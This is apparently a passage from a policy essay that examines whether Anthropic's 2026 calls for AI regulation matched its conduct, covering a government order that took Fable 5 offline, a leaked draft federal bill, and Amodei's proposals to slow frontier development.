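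Several people who usually oppose AI regulation drew the opposite lesson from Brown's. Thierer and Neil Chilson wrote that the episode showed why Congress had to pass a balanced law with clear standards. Ball argued that the United States now licensed AI models under rules nobody could read, while the administration used its insistence that it was not regulating AI as an excuse to reject laws that would restrain it.

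Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, wanted neither companies nor the government to have full control. She told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*) that a good middle ground needs a government agency with enough technical skill to examine how companies build and test their models. She would add outside audits and legal liability, so that companies must show they are not taking unreasonable risks.

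Toner also thinks a model's public release is a poor time for the main safety check, because companies are eager to launch and will push for any test or approval to be quick. She suggests assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the public can use them. Anthropic's framework includes a similar measure, with risk reports every six months.

The Fable 5 shutdown supports her point about release. Anthropic and the US government had both tested the safeguards before the launch, but a finding that reached the White House two days later still led to a shutdown. New jailbreaks can appear at any time, so even strict prior approval would need a rule for handling them. After the order, Anthropic started drafting such a rule with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score a jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing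 tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

Amazon's finding would score very low on added ability by Anthropic's own tests. That makes the draft look a little convenient for the company, but a shared scale would have given Amodei and Bessent something specific to argue about. It would still matter who scores the jailbreak. The government would have to either trust the company, which has the most to lose, or do the scoring itself, which would take the expertise that Toner wants officials to have.

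The order showed that an American government would stop a leading AI company from selling its best product. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants a ban on building superintelligence, took it as proof that past inaction does not guarantee future inaction. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky said he could not yet tell whether the result would be good or bad. He liked that the order undermined the belief that no government would dare to intervene, but he disliked that it was selective and expected someone to overrule it.

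### Anthropic's behaviour under the order

Anthropic repeated its call for government power over AI on the night both models went offline. On 30 June it asked again for strong regulation that applied equally to every leading developer, although in the same post it promised to work towards a voluntary standard. This is some evidence that the request was sincere, because a company that had made it only to look responsible might have stopped asking once the government used its power.

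It is fairly weak evidence, because by then a law would also have protected Anthropic. A statute with published reasons and a right of appeal would have made a repeat of what happened on Friday 12 June less likely. Anthropic had been asking to give up some freedom, but after the order it was also asking for protection from an administration that disliked it. A company that cared only about its revenue could have asked for the same thing.

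Anthropic's conduct during the calls is just as hard to judge. Sacks accused the company of putting "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Mowshowitz thought the order was foolish, but he also believed that Amodei should have taken Fable 5 down when officials asked, then argued with them. That would have set a useful precedent for cases where a company is sure its model is safe and is badly wrong. A few days offline would have cost Anthropic money, but its refusal led to almost three weeks offline.

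On the other hand, Anthropic had reviewed the evidence and concluded that it was harmless. A company can sincerely want regulators to have the power to stop it and still ask them for a reason. A harder test of Anthropic's sincerity would be an order against a model it still believed was safe, issued through the process it had proposed, with an independent finding and proper notice. The June order was too far from that process to show whether Anthropic would accept such an order.

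## Whether Anthropic's later lobbying matched its request

If Anthropic meant what it proposed in June, the laws it later lobbied for should closely resemble its framework. A company can publicly support strict rules while privately asking legislators for milder ones, and few people will ever compare the two. On 16 October 2026, Politico published Anthropic's private request, a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that the company had been giving to congressional offices.

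### Lobbying in the states

In June Anthropic promised "substantial financial backing" for its policy goals. It is unclear how much of that money the company has since spent, or on which bills and political groups, though its requests to legislators are easier to trace. The $350 million it pledged that month was for economic research and a fellowship, not lobbying.

WIRED reported in July that Anthropic was pressing states to go beyond the transparency laws it had supported in California and New York. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, said that "transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems. Amodei's June essay had made the same argument, so in this respect the company's lobbying matched its public request. But Fernandez said Anthropic thought only the federal government, not the states, should be able to block a model.

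Some of Anthropic's other lobbying more obviously served its own interests. In June it sent the US government a letter accusing the Chinese company Alibaba of distilling Anthropic's models. According to WIRED, some AI researchers saw the letter as an attempt to get Chinese open-weight models banned, which would push thousands of American businesses towards Anthropic's products. The letter is consistent with the channels for reporting distillation proposed in the June framework, which would also help the leading companies. Fernandez said that none of the state bills Anthropic had endorsed specifically targeted open models.

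WIRED also noted that AI companies had mounted no comparable campaign for laws on job losses, data centres or chatbots' effects on children. Anthropic had published a detailed plan on jobs in June, but put much less effort into getting it passed. These priorities are consistent with an honest belief that catastrophe is the greatest danger, but also with reluctance to pay the taxes on AI use that the plan lists as an option.

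### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei publicly demanded more in mid-September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough, partly because AI had advanced so fast since the summer. He argued that companies also had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

Under Amodei's plan, AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, governments and companies in democratic countries would jointly control the pace of development, and the United States would seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The first proposal went well beyond the June framework, whose evaluators would review a report every six months. Embedded evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished products. Amodei argued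 that nobody could verify a promise to slow down without them.

Karpf reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the plan, but he doubted that evaluators inside a company could stay independent. The plan did not bind Altman or Musk, so their approval is weak evidence of what either would do.

Anthropic committed to the first part immediately. By the end of November, Amodei reported that embedded evaluators had begun working with the company and that a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended similar steps across the industry. This is some evidence that Anthropic was sincere, because no law required it to let in outsiders who might embarrass it. But during the same weeks, its lobbyists were showing Congress a bill that had no limits on pace and was weaker than the June framework in several ways.

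### When the government could stop a model

The table compares the June framework with the draft as described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

| | June framework | Draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounds for stopping a model** | Missing or inadequate evaluations, or a finding of significant risk | A foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
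| **Who decides** | An agency or, as an option, a court | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to |
| **Evaluators** | Government helps to set standards | Evaluators certify themselves and register with the Commerce Department |
| **State safety laws** | Overridden only by an equally strong federal law | Overridden on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
| **Liability** | State claims continue | State common-law claims continue |

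Having the agency go to court was one of the options Anthropic had published in June, but the grounds for doing so changed much more. Under the June proposal, a company that skipped a required evaluation could have been barred from releasing further models. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to show that a disaster was close and would come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

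That change would have helped Anthropic itself. Under the June framework, but not under the draft, an agency could have held Fable 5 back over the outside reviews that Anthropic lacked at release. Whatever the drafters intended, they removed a regulator's easiest ground for stopping Anthropic's own launch, which supports the view that the June framework was self-interested.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics on X that the draft took its risk threshold directly from California law. The figures match, but California's SB 53 uses them to define the risks that companies must plan for and report on. The draft used them to decide when a court could stop a model, and also required the danger to be imminent. If a model could help a group build a weapon over the next year, the risk might meet California's definition but not be imminent enough for a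 court to stop the model under the draft.

The court would have decided every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would also have had to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model available.

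Cimino wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with dangerous workplaces, but under a standard strict enough to prevent abuse. He accepted that this standard "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz, who reproduced Cimino's reply, objected that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while some mistakes with advanced AI could be permanent. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first, and the company to have quick access to the courts afterwards.

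The Fable 5 shutdown partly supports each of them. A finding that looks minor kept the model offline for almost three weeks, which Cimino's standard is meant to prevent. But Anthropic could recover from three weeks of lost sales, while the harm from leaving a truly dangerous model online might be irreversible. A suspension that lapsed after a few days unless a judge extended it would limit both kinds of mistake. The June framework had suggested similar temporary measures for cases where a catastrophe was imminent.

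Hashim thought Anthropic had written the draft to protect itself after its treatment by a "capricious" administration. The draft fits that description in one respect, because it barred every other agency and official from suspending a model. But Cimino said it would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers in place, and the Commerce Department had used export controls against Fable 5. If Cimino is right, the department would have had a slow, demanding process under the new law and a fast one with hardly any written limits under existing law, so the draft would have given Anthropic little protection against a repeat of 12 June.

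### Who would check the companies

The draft dropped the June safeguards against companies choosing the least demanding evaluator. It let evaluators certify themselves and never gave the Commerce Department the power to set standards for them. A company could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. Anthropic had described this problem four months earlier, so the company can't have overlooked it. Of the differences between the two texts, this one is the hardest to attribute to wording.

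It is also hard to explain as a concession to Congress. In July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which also requires outside evaluators, but with standards and licences. Nobody knows whether that bill could pass, but members of both parties had already proposed stricter terms than Anthropic was asking for.

The draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. Hashim praised its rules on companies' security and its approach to automated AI research and models that escape containment. It would also have required evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours. A company that wanted only weak rules had no reason to add these provisions, which are the best evidence in the draft that some of its authors cared about the dangers.

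### State laws and liability

The draft did not meet the condition Anthropic had set in June for overriding state safety laws, because it lacked the framework's safeguards on evaluators and made models harder to block. Yet it would have overridden large parts of the laws Anthropic had helped pass in California, New York and Illinois.

The FRONTIER Act would override the same kind of laws, according to Hashim, but Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Fernandez had told WIRED in July that Anthropic wanted to reserve this power for the federal government, although he called the question an evolving conversation. That part of the draft therefore looks like company policy rather than a mistake.

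The draft matched the June framework most closely on liability. Cimino said it preserved state common law, so people harmed by a model could still sue for compensation. But they might have lost the chance to prevent the harm, and compensation is a poor substitute for prevention if the harm is a catastrophe. Calvin thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is under existing law to get a court order restricting a model's development.

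Critics also disliked how hard the law would have been to update. The Commerce Department could not have set standards for what counts as a safe model, and states could no longer have set their own, so only Congress could have made the rules stricter. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, said that a law overriding state protections should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". Amodei had similarly warned in June that detailed rules written too early would miss the real risks.

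### Anthropic's first explanations

An Anthropic spokesperson initially defended the draft, saying it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). By the following Tuesday, the company was on the defensive, Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*.

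Cimino's reply was more conciliatory. He said federal policymakers had wanted to see the June framework as a bill, and his team had translated it into legal language for a small number of congressional offices. The draft omitted some of what Anthropic wanted, including the ideas in Amodei's September essay, which were so new that the company was still working out whether it could turn them into law.

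This is a fair explanation for the missing limits on pace, but not for the missing standards for evaluators, which were in the framework that Cimino's team was translating.

He also said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not restrict regulation somewhere, so supporters of a safety law had to offer them something on preemption. Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that everyone in Washington treats a draft bill as an opening request, so by circulating this one Anthropic showed that it could accept terms he considered unacceptable. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger, because legislators who want weaker rules will bargain down from wherever Anthropic starts.

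In an earlier post, which Hashim quotes, Mowshowitz wrote more bluntly that he suspected Anthropic feared having rules enforced against it more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. Hashim added that the timing was bad because stronger state laws were on the way after a summer of AI incidents and public warnings from companies' own employees, and a weak federal law could have blocked them.

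Cimino promised to revise the language on preemption, which he called "not precise enough". The new version would make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He offered to discuss the threshold for risk and the court's standard of proof further, but proposed no specific change to either.

### The principles and promises of November

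On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with what he called an early outline of legislation. It rests on five principles:

- companies must assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders must test the models and audit the companies;
- embedded evaluators must have access like an employee's;
- a speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- governments and companies must control the pace of AI progress.

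The first two cover much the same ground as the June framework, and the other three go beyond both that framework and the leaked draft. Embedded evaluators and a slower pace were already in Amodei's September essay, before anyone outside Washington had seen the draft, so the backlash cannot have produced those two. He might still have been trying to repair the damage from the leak, which had happened six weeks earlier.

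The speed limit would probably constrain Anthropic more than most companies, because it would apply only to companies with frontier models, which would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. This proposal fits the charge of regulatory capture less well than the June exemptions and reporting channels do.

Anthropic also adopted a version of the rule for itself, with a wait of only 14 days. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, criticized this harshly. In September he had compared AI companies to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 km/h to 85.

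He was disappointed because 14-day waits would add little delay. Häggström supposed that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, which Parekh relayed from Reuters, would add 360 to 540 days. Even these totals overstate the delay, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

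The 14 days are still a real restriction on a company racing its competitors, and Amodei described them as a first small step. Together with the training delay Anthropic announced the same day, they suggest that he wants the slower pace he keeps asking for, at least if others slow down too. They are weaker evidence of what the company's lobbyists will accept, because the essay is an outline, and in June an outline with many good options became a bill with few of them.

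Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the proposals in Amodei's essay met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic."

### Amodei's account of the draft

Amodei gave his own explanation of the draft on Monday 7 December, more than seven weeks after the leak. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) paraphrases him as saying he had not read the text. He agreed with Cimino that congressional offices had asked for it, but said the team had gone beyond its task by turning legislative concepts into a complete document, and that the document's language on preemption was too broad. He described the document as less than a formal bill and said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

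This supports the third reading, that Anthropic wanted roughly what it said in June but did not control its own lobbying. Other facts also fit it. Anthropic's state team was asking for tougher laws while its federal team circulated a text that would have overridden many of them. Its chief executive was writing about slowing AI down while his staff offered Congress a bill that did not mention a slowdown.

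But the explanation covers only part of the draft. According to EconoTimes, Amodei admitted a mistake on preemption and on the form of the document. EconoTimes reports no such admission about letting evaluators certify themselves or about the high bar for blocking a model, which were the larger departures from the June request. His explanation is also hard to reconcile with the company's first response in October, when a spokesperson recommended the draft's policies to Congress. If the team had plainly exceeded its instructions, someone at Anthropic should have noticed before the company defended the draft.

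Not reading the draft is a weak excuse. Amodei's June essay centred on binding federal rules, and the draft was the text most likely to shape them. His failure to read it suggests that the details of the law mattered less to him or the company than the public argument for having one, though it doesn't show that he was insincere.

Amodei said he would personally join Anthropic's lobbying on federal and state AI policy in the coming months, which will make the poor-control reading easier to test. If the revised text restores standards for evaluators and lets the government act when a company skips a review, the October draft will look more like a blunder. If a bill he has read still omits those terms, it will be much harder to blame his staff.
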